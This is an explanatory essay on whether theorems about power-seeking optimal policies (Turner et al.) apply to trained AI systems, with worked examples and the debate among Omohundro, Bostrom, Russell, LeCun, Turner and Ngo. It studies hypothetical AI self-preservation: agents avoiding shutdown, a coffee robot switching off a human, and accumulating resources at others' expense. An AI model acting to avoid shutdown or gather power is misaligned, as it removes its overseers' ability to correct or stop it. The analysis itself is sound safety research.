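# Do theorems about power-seeking optimal policies apply to trained AI systems?

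## What were the power-seeking theorems meant to settle?

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which staying switched on, keeping options open or gaining control over the environment helps an artificial agent achieve most of the goals it could have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) presents the best-known result, which concerns agents that pursue their goals perfectly. Training an AI system does not guarantee that it will do this, so how far the theorems apply to real systems is debatable. Several researchers have proved further results to try to narrow the gap between the theorems and trained systems.

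The theorems were meant to settle an older dispute. Some people argue that a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to survive and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Others reply that people who expect this are projecting the instincts of evolved animals onto machines.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential case for worry in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot values only chess, it will act to prevent being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, since more of these helps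 with almost any goal. Omohundro also gave a reason to expect such systems to pursue goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics, which always maximises one measure of value. The later theorems are about this kind of idealised agent.

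In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general claim, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such means, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, because people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to. He also allowed exceptions, such as software that can copy itself, which may care little about the survival of one copy so long as something with the same goal carries on.

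In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against this line of thought in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They said that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, that AI systems went through no such selection, and that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and supplies none of its own. In the public exchange among AI researchers that followed, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a toy model. In it, an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button is then part of the best solution, although nobody gave the agent a wish to dominate or survive. LeCun replied that no competent designer would leave out the safeguards,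 that people could correct a bad objective once its effects showed, and that subgoals steer behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had optimised its platform for clicks and later had to stop.

Russell was right about the toy model, since the claim about the button is a calculation. But one model with one goal does not show how often the same thing happens with other goals or in other environments. Late in the exchange, LeCun said that existing AI systems learn in advance to optimise an objective and then carry out their task without regard to it. This matters more here than his points about safeguards because, if he is right, the system need not carry out the best solution to the stated problem.

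The disagreement continues in Quanta Magazine's sceptical essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). In it, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve what people ask of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers that human intelligence, the one kind everybody knows, does not work like this. A person who goes to fetch someone a coffee, she says, does not start by accumulating all the world's resources.

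Hinton and Mitchell are partly talking about different things, and a distinction drawn by the philosopher David Thorstad helps separate them. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. So one can accept Goal Realization and still doubt Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit is much harder to doubt for an agent that always takes the best action for its complete set of goals, since it will adopt a useful means whenever the best plan includes it. This is a large part of why the assumption of perfect optimality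 matters in the formal arguments.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already formally modelled how an agent that always picks its best strategy tends to seize resources, but they assumed that resources open up further actions. Turner and colleagues wanted to derive the tendency from the structure of the environment, to find out whether the worry about power-seeking rests on anything besides anthropomorphism. They used optimal behaviour as a formal stand-in for high intelligence and proved that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

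### An agent at a fork

The theorems use the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. One branch leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall from which the robot can enter room A, B or C, where it then stays.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another. The example has six states, and every move in it is certain to succeed, though in general an action may have several possible results. What happens next depends only on the agent's present state and action, not on how it got there.

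OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. The agents in the 2021 theorem have access to the full state, which is already a simplification, since a robot with a camera, for example, has only observations.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and those numbers define what counts as doing well. Here is one possible assignment for the robot:

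| State | Where the robot can go next | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | Shutdown or hall | 0 |
| Shutdown | Nowhere else | 0.5 |
| Hall | Room A, B or C | 0 |
| Room A | Nowhere else | 1 |
| Room B | Nowhere else | 0.2 |
| Room C | Nowhere else | 0 |

In the formalism, shutdown is a state like any other, and a reward function can assign it any number. A robot that has been switched off never leaves that state, so it keeps receiving that number as reward at every later step, odd as this may seem.

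A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The robot has two choices at the fork and three in the hall, and none elsewhere, which makes six policies if it never acts at random. To compare them one adds up the reward along the path that each policy produces. The discount rate, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less: the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R$ the reward function, the total is

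$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t).$$

With $\gamma$ near 1 the agent is far-sighted, and with $\gamma$ near 0 it cares about little beyond the next step.

The robot reaches shutdown at step 1 and collects 0.5 per step from then on, for a total of $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. It reaches room A at step 2 at the earliest and collects 1 per step there, for a total of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, shutdown is worth 4.5 and room A is worth 8.1. At $\gamma = 0.3$, shutdown is worth more, at about 0.21 compared with 0.13 for room A. The two are equal at $\gamma = 0.5$, and below that the higher reward in room A doesn't make up for the extra step.

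For a given reward function, an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward from every state, including states that following the policy would never lead to. For the table above and $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy takes the hall and then room A. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy for each reward function, and can have several.

These definitions don't favour survival. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and room A, switching itself off becomes the robot's best move at every discount rate above zero. A claim that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown must therefore be about many reward functions taken together, and proving it requires a way to compare how many favour each branch.

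### How training produces a policy

One can find the optimal policy for six states with pencil and paper. Nobody can list and compare all the policies for a robot in a real building or a program that plays a complicated video game, so engineers use trial and error instead. The policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each available action.

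In the simplest version of gradient-based reinforcement learning, training repeats a short cycle. The policy acts for a while, with some randomness in its choices. The training program adds up the reward that followed. It then nudges the parameters in the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely, by an amount that depends on how much reward they brought. As Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* explains the aim, actions that lead to high reward should come up more often in future attempts. In symbols, one basic form of the update is

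$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the total discounted reward of the attempt, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the action fastest. Practical algorithms use the same principle with many additions, such as comparing the reward with what the agent would normally get.

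The result is a learned policy: whatever policy the training process actually produces, whether or not it is optimal for anything.

The robot example shows how a learned policy can differ from the optimal one. With the rewards in the table and $\gamma = 0.9$, an untrained robot that picks among the three rooms at random gets only 3.24 on average from entering the hall, because most of those attempts end in room B or room C. Shutdown gives 4.5. The first updates therefore make the robot more likely, on average, to switch itself off, even though the optimal policy enters the hall. The attempts that do reach the hall teach the robot to prefer room A. If it comes to choose room A slightly more than half the time, with the rest split evenly between B and C, entering the hall becomes better than shutdown, and the updates at the fork begin to favor the hall on average.

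Whether this happens in time depends on the starting parameters, the size of the steps and luck in the early attempts. A robot that starts out strongly favouring shutdown will rarely see the hall, so it will learn slowly what lies beyond it, and training may well stop before it finds out. The opposite error is also possible. If shutdown has the highest reward but the starting policy almost never chooses it, a short training run can leave a robot that stays on only because it started out that way, even though the optimal policy would shut down.

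Longer training and better algorithms help, but they do not guarantee an optimal policy in general. For neural networks, the usual theoretical result is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. Such a point can be a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy although a large one would. Stronger results exist for some special problems. But *Policy gradients*, a set of lecture notes from RL Theory, describes limitations of the method that remain even when the policy can represent every possible choice and the gradient is exact. A large network trained on samples meets neither condition.

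Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise, because the field keeps working to bring learned policies closer to optimality. That was a reasonable hope, but a policy can collect nearly all the available reward and still behave differently from the optimal one in the rare states where somebody tries to switch it off. The question is then which conclusions about optimal policies also hold for learned ones.

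## What does the 2021 theorem prove about optimal policies?

The "2021 theorem" is a family of results with different conditions. Turner and colleagues report in their abstract that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, if the agent maximises its average reward, to head for larger sets of possible final states. "Options", "power" and "most" have exact meanings here, and "most" is a weaker claim than it seems.

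The paper's running example has eight states, pictured here as parts of a small building. From the start state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a left lobby or enter a right lobby. The left lobby leads to rooms L1 and L2, and the right lobby leads to rooms R1 and R2. The agent can then move back and forth between the two rooms on its side, but it can never return to a lobby or the start. The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 indefinitely, but must go straight back to L1 from L2.

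### Options and power

How well a policy does depends only on which states the agent visits and when. Turner and colleagues record this in a *state visit distribution*, a list with one entry per state that adds up the agent's discounted visits to it. For a policy $\pi$ that begins in state $s$,

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the environment.

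If the robot at the fork in the corridor enters the hall and settles in room A, its visit distribution with $\gamma = 0.9$ is 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the hall, 8.1 for room A and 0 for the other states. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the total discounted reward, which is again 8.1. The entries of any visit distribution sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they divide that total among the states.

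The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions that its policies can produce from there, and the paper writes this set as $\mathcal{F}(s)$. A shut-down agent has one option. From L1 the agent has two, since it can stay or alternate between L1 and L2. From R1 it has three, since it can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there. Alternating between R1 and R2 can tie with settling in one of them, but no reward function makes it the single best choice. The paper calls such options dominated, and the proofs don't need to include them.

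For power, the paper starts from a common philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for reward function $R$ earns from state $s$, then averaging it over many reward functions measures how well placed an optimal agent is in general. With two corrections this becomes POWER, which the paper writes in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

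$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into a per-step average, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

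Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent gets the same number for ever, and that number is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From R1 the agent can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3. Room L1 comes out in between, at

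$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

or about 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$. When L2 happens to be the better room, the agent can be there only every other step.

An action counts as power-seeking relative to another if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. This definition implies nothing about what the agent wants. For a far-sighted agent, the comparison matters mainly when an action can't be undone. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01.

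All these figures depend on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ always puts the only reward on the shutdown state, shutdown has more POWER than R1. A claim that R1 gives more power than shutdown *in general* therefore needs a comparison that doesn't rest on a single distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements. A permutation reassigns the rewards among the states, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions that permutations can make from it. In the eight-state building, a reward function that gives each state a different reward has an orbit of 40,320 members. One that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight.

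Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as whether going right is optimal (1 if so, 0 if not) and whether going left is. The paper writes $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ if, in every orbit,

$$\big|\{R' : f_1(R') > f_2(R')\}\big| \;\geq\; \big|\{R' : f_1(R') < f_2(R')\}\big|,$$

where $R'$ runs over the members of the orbit and the bars count them. This is an orbit-level tendency: at least as many members of every orbit favour one choice as favour its rival. The paper's definition covers distributions over reward functions, which one can permute in the same way. A single known reward function is the special case in which the distribution puts all its weight on that function.

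"At least as many" allows ties. Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The agent should go right if the reward is in one of the three states on the right, and left if it is in one of the three on the left. If the reward is at the start or in shutdown, neither direction has an advantage. Three reward functions in the orbit therefore favor each direction.

A penalty gives a different result. Now let one state have a reward of −1 and all others 0. For every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the best moves at the start are these:

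| State with the penalty | Best moves at the start |
|---|---|
| Start | Shut down, left or right |
| Shutdown | Left or right |
| Left lobby | Shut down or right |
| L1 | Shut down or right |
| L2 | Shut down, left or right |
| Right lobby | Shut down or left |
| R1 | Shut down, left or right |
| R2 | Shut down, left or right |

Of the two moves, only right is optimal when the penalty is in the left lobby or in L1, and only left is optimal when it is in the right lobby. The moves are equally good in the orbit's other five members, so the orbit favours right by two to one.

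If the larger set has an extra option that isn't dominated, the tendency does not also hold in reverse, so in at least one orbit strictly more members favour the larger set than the smaller one. This can't be true of every orbit, because a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit and makes all actions equally good. Turner and colleagues also note that counting gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

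### Having more options

Under Proposition 6.6, if the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the first state tends to have at least as much POWER, at every discount rate. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. For example, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns staying in L1 into staying in R1, and alternating between the left rooms into alternating between the right ones. Moving from R1 to R2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left. So R1 tends to have more POWER than L1, and both tend to have more than shutdown. These comparisons hold only in pairs, since the orbit members that rank L1 above shutdown need not be the ones that rank R1 above L1.

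Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other. Then the action with more options tends to be power-seeking if the agent can't return to the present state after taking the other action. It also tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking those actions, or equivalent ones, in the present state. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. They apply to going right rather than left in the building, with the swap extended to the two lobbies.

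On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of phoning a friend before going shopping. You can ask for a lift or say that you hate them. If you say you hate them, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except get the lift. Keeping the friend therefore tends to be optimal, however patient you are. Turner also called the condition "pretty delicate", because the smaller set of possibilities has to fit exactly inside the larger one, step for step.

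Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the choice between shutting down and going left. An agent that shuts down is at rest after one step, while an agent that goes left has to pass through the lobby first, and no swap of states turns "start, shutdown, shutdown" into a path through a lobby to a room. Thorstad overlooks this in a deliberately simplified account of the model, which states that going left tends to be at least as good as shutting down at any discount rate. The penalty table is a counterexample. Shutting down is a best move and going left is not when the penalty is in the left lobby or in L1, while the reverse holds only when the penalty is on shutdown. The 2021 paper's conclusion about shutdown relies on a different result about average reward, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote.

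### The swap behind the proofs

The proofs pair each reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set. In the building example, $\text{left}(R)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get by going left under reward function $R$, and $\text{right}(R)$ is the highest it can get by going right. The reward function $\phi R$ is $R$ with the rewards of each left-hand state and its right-hand partner swapped.

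Every path on the left has a twin on the right that earns the same under $\phi R$ as the original earns under $R$. The best path on the right under $\phi R$ is at least as good as any such twin, so $\text{right}(\phi R) \geq \text{left}(R)$. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so applying the same fact to $\phi R$ gives $\text{right}(R) \geq \text{left}(\phi R)$. Now suppose that $R$ favours left, meaning that $\text{left}(R) > \text{right}(R)$. Then

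$$\text{right}(\phi R) \;\geq\; \text{left}(R) \;>\; \text{right}(R) \;\geq\; \text{left}(\phi R),$$

and so $\phi R$ favours right. Two different reward functions never have the same partner. In any orbit, therefore, the members that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

This pairing explains the two-to-one split in the penalty example. A penalty in the right lobby favours left, and its partner, a penalty in the left lobby, favours right. A penalty in L1 also favours right, but its partner, a penalty in R1, favours neither side because the agent can still settle in R2. The second room on the right therefore gives that side one more favourable case.

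A full proof also has to account for every other action, because going left is optimal only if it is at least as good as shutting down too. In the building this is easy, because the swap leaves the shutdown state's value unchanged. If there were a back door to the left-hand rooms, the swap would change the value of using it, and the pairing could fail. Proposition 6.9 therefore restricts how the agent can enter the two regions. The argument for POWER is the same, but with averages over a distribution instead of single totals.

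The proof uses optimality only where its chain of inequalities compares the best path on one side with the best path on the other, because an optimal agent always finds the best path. The proof doesn't refer to instincts or a wish to survive, so the charge of anthropomorphism doesn't apply to the mathematics.

### Where far-sighted agents end up

To deal with shutdown, Turner and colleagues turn to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run. Rewards along the way don't matter, however large, because no finite number of steps affects the long-run average. The average depends on the share of its time that the agent eventually spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call a list of these shares a *recurrent state distribution*, and this section uses the term "long-run outcome" instead. Formally, it is the limit of $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$ as $\gamma$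 approaches 1.

The building has six long-run outcomes. The agent can be shut down forever, stay in L1, split its time between L1 and L2, stay in R1, stay in R2, or split its time between R1 and R2. The lobbies no longer appear in any outcome, which removes the obstacle to comparing shutdown with the rest.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from the same state. One set must contain a copy of the other, and the non-dominated outcomes outside the two sets must share no states with those inside them, so that swapping the smaller set with its copy leaves the outside outcomes unchanged. Under these conditions, at least as many members of every orbit make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. If the larger set also has a non-dominated outcome with no counterpart in the smaller set, the reverse tendency does not hold.

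Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting state, one in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least two such states, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one. If it can also be sure of reaching a third, the reverse tendency does not hold. The corollary compares one resting state with all other long-run outcomes combined, so it doesn't imply that any particular alternative is optimal more often than that state.

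The corridor robot, for example, has four resting states, which are shutdown and rooms A, B and C. Its rewards were 1, 0.5, 0.2 and three zeros, and there are 120 ways to distribute them among the six states. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four resting states in 30 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 90. An average-optimal robot therefore enters the hall for three quarters of the orbit. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the split is still 90 to 30. At $\gamma = 0.3$, where the reward in the hall weighs more heavily, it is 81 to 39. With more rooms behind the hall, the share of the orbit in which shutdown is optimal would shrink.

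An agent can tend not to stay in a state and still pass through it. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot can idle in the middle of a room, which makes that spot a resting state. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to idle there permanently, but they may well walk across it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so a policy that ends up anywhere else must never enter shutdown.

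The paper's best-known illustration is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In the scene it discusses, a ghost on the left is about to catch the player. Being caught leads to a "game over" state, which shows the final configuration of the board and never changes. The player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going another way. The example keeps the rules of movement but discards the usual score, so the reward function can be anything. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to go left. In the interview, Turner explained that if a goal gives its highest reward to dying here, swapping that reward with the one for dying on level 53 creates a new goal for which it is optimal to survive until then.

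This conclusion depends on how one models the end of the game. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens if the game has a single "game over" screen, however the player reaches it. Turner conceded that average-optimal policies then need not tend to stay alive. If every game ends on that screen, every policy has the same long-run average reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer a long game to a short one. Filan thought this made perfectly far-sighted agents a poor model of what a smart agent would do. Turner agreed and suggested looking instead at agents with a discount rate slightly below 1, which still care somewhat about how they spend the time before the end.

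For such agents, the paper proves less. It shows that POWER changes continuously as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks power in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. It leaves the corresponding result for *optimal* actions to future work. The paper has no general theorem that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions at some fixed discount rate such as 0.99, although a direct count answers this question for the robot's 120 reward functions.

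### Why the result is not a tautology

Even if power is defined as the ability to achieve goals, seeking power is not always the best way to achieve a goal. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix, in which the agent can go north or north-east. With uniform random rewards and $\gamma = 1$, north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more power, but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, while going north-east is optimal with a probability of 2/3.

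From the northern state the agent can reach three long-run outcomes, and from the north-eastern state it can reach two of the same three. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going north is better when the best outcome is the one that north-east cannot reach, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, going north only takes longer. POWER averages over goals, so an extra option can raise it even though the option doesn't help with most goals. Whether an action is optimal, by contrast, depends on the particular goal. In the interview Turner compared this to a person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. An upgrade that takes one extra step would add the missing place, but for nearly every destination it is better to leave at once.

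The same example also disproves the orbit-level version of the claim, because north tends to lead to more POWER but doesn't tend to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the counterexample and says in a caption that power-seeking is "not necessarily convergently instrumental".

Theorem 6.13 doesn't rule out such cases, because it concerns where the agent ends up, not which action it takes on the way. To draw a conclusion about actions, Turner and colleagues need a choice between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, where one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to seek power and to be average-optimal. The counterexample doesn't meet this condition because its two sets overlap. Turner and colleagues think that choices that do meet it are reasonably common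 where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is the clearest case.

### Limits of the theorem itself

Even for optimal agents, the results cover only some situations. Besides an agent that sees the full state, they assume a finite number of states. Turner said on AXRP that the paper by itself shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, partly because of the full observability and partly because it is about optimal policies. (An appendix to the paper defines a version of POWER for agents that fall short of the optimum.)

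The symmetry conditions also restrict the theorem, though many standard reinforcement learning environments are regular enough to meet them. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes fall into three matching groups. But if transition probabilities differ slightly between parts of the environment, one set of outcomes may not have an exact copy inside another, and then the theorem does not apply. Turner suspected that changing a single transition probability by 0.0001 would weaken the conclusion only a little, but the paper leaves "almost similar" sets to future work.

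The results also assume that reward depends only on the current state. Turner said in the interview that if goals can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, the tendency disappears, at least in deterministic environments, because as many such goals favour one action as favour any other. If goals depend only on the observations, the tendency returns and can be very strong. The result therefore depends on an assumption about what goals are about, as well as on the structure of the environment.

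None of the theorems implies that power-seeking harms anyone else. In an MDP, other people and machines are part of the environment, and their behaviour is built into the transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. On AXRP, Turner described early work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. The players' power in these games adds up to at least that constant, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two bad chess players both have the power to win because the other plays badly, and their total power falls as they improve. Turner had no formal result for games in which both sides can gain, which Filan thought were closer to the real world.

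In their boldest claim, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results and conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this step. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those goals could include helping people or saving the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. These points don't disprove the conjecture, but proving it would require a model that explicitly includes resources and other agents, and an argument that taking the resources leads to the larger set of outcomes.

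## Why does the proof not carry over to trained policies?

The 2021 proof relies on optimal agents always taking the branch that offers the best path. A learned policy can fail to do this for several unrelated reasons. It may score slightly below the maximum, it may never have discovered the best path, or it may not be aiming at the reward at all. In each case training has not produced an optimal policy, but the three undermine the argument in different ways, and further training helps with some more than with others.

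### Nearly optimal, and still shutting down

Suppose the corridor robot now works in a larger building. It starts at the fork in 1% of its training episodes. In the rest, it starts elsewhere, does other work and never reaches the fork. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. From the first step after the fork, the robot collects 0.1 more reward per step if it enters the hall than if it shuts down, so entering the hall is optimal.

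On a per-step scale, with the total discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$, a robot that does everything else perfectly but always shuts down at the fork gives up

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001.$$

The three factors are the share of episodes that start at the fork, the discount for the one step before the difference begins, and the size of the difference. Judged only by its score, the policy looks almost perfect, but at the fork it always does the opposite of what the optimal policy does.

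The theorem gives no help here because an orbit-level tendency counts how many reward functions favour each branch and ignores by how much. To draw a conclusion about a nearly optimal policy, one also needs the margin. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the policy can fall short of the maximum average, $p$ the share of episodes that start at the fork, and $\Delta$ the advantage of the hall per step. If the robot never acts at random, it is certain to enter the hall only when

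$$p\,\gamma\,\Delta > \varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no reward function satisfies this condition, since $\Delta$ can't exceed 1. A policy within 0.01 of the maximum can therefore take any action at the fork.

A tighter limit restores part of the result. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an optimal robot in the original corridor still enters the hall for 90 of the orbit's 120 reward functions and shuts down for the other 30. If the robot may fall short of optimal by up to 0.006 overall, it can lose up to 0.6 in the episodes that start at the fork. It must then enter the hall for 48 of the reward functions and shut down for 8, and it can do either for the other 64. The tendency to enter the hall is stronger where only one choice stays within the limit, at 6 to 1 compared with 3 to 1 for an optimal robot. But for more than half of the orbit, the choice now depends on how training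 happened to go.

Training corrects mistakes at the fork slowly, because the robot gets direct feedback about the fork in only one in a hundred episodes. If people try to switch the robot off in one in a million episodes, it can choose wrongly every time they try and lose at most a millionth of the attainable score.

### Options the agent never finds

So far the robot could have known what lay behind both branches. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can't find out. They point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Their definition of POWER has this flaw because it measures what the agent could achieve with the best policy that exists, even if the agent could never find that policy.

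In their example, the agent starts at a junction and has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions in every state, a number with ten billion zeros. From the start, half the actions lead to a left junction and half to a right one. From the left junction, half the actions lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. From the right junction, one action leads to final state 3, another leads to final state 4, and all the others lead to final state 5. An agent that explores by acting at random will soon discover how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it will not find states 3 and 4 in any realistic amount of time.

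Turner and colleagues represent what the agent knows by a function, pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy that the agent is aware of. Suboptimal POWER uses the value of this policy where ordinary POWER uses the value of the optimal one:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lim_{\gamma^* \to \gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\Big].$$

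Here $R$ is a random reward function from $\mathcal{D}$, and $s'$ is the state the agent reaches one step after $s$. The limit extends the definition to $\gamma = 1$.

The table below assumes that rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that $\gamma = 1$. The paper works out the values at the start, and the other columns follow in the same way.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER at the left junction | POWER at the right junction | How often it goes right |
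|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach states 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

An optimal agent goes right for three fifths of reward functions, because three of the five final states are on the right. The partly informed agent goes left for two thirds of them, because it knows of two final states on the left and only one on the right. Both pick the best outcome they know how to reach. Ignorance can therefore reverse a tendency, because options that an agent can't find don't affect which way it goes.

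Shutdown is less vulnerable to this problem than most choices, because the agent only has to know of one better alternative. Turner made this point in an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that, given a randomly chosen reward function, people can usually think of a better policy than dying, so a more capable agent should be able to as well. He used chess as an analogy, saying he did not know how Garry Kasparov would open a game but was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. He rejected the bolder inference that real agents will tend to perform a convoluted series of actions if it would make them godlike.

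A small calculation supports him. Suppose that rewards are independent and identically distributed, and that a far-sighted agent knows how to reach $k$ final states besides shutdown. At least one of those states has a higher reward than shutdown for $k/(k+1)$ of reward functions, which is half when $k = 1$ and ten elevenths when $k = 10$. So an agent needs only modest knowledge for most reward functions to favor avoiding shutdown, provided that it compares its options by their reward.

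### A cheat sheet and a skill

Ngo's main objection was that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. He said that in an environment anything like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. He called an optimal policy written as a table of the best action for every state "a cheat sheet" rather than skill at a task, and said the two look alike only in very simple cases. He compared studying such policies to drawing conclusions about intelligence from the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything anyone could say.

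Turner answered that physicists start with a spherical cow and then ask which differences from real cows matter. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass, and that the model appeared to predict it would roll downhill but really predicted it would swallow the hill.

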